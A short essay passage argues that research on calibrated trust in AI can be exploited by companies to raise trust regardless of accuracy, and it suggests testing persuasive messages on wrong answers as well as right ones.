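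The usual reply is that the aim is calibrated trust, which can mean less trust. Kox gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator was streaming a television show. Regulators and users can also learn from the same experiments which reassurances to ignore. For example, the experiments showed that labelling a chatbot as AI does not limit its influence. Without that finding, legislators might have gone on relying on such labels.

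This reply is sound for the research, but it doesn't bind companies that use the findings. A firm earns money when people use its product, so it has a reason to adopt the findings that raise trust and ignore the rest. Outsiders can check a company's testing more easily than its intentions. The company could test each message on wrong answers as well as right ones and publish both results. If a message raises trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones, the company has found a way to gain trust but hasn't helped users tell which answers deserve it.
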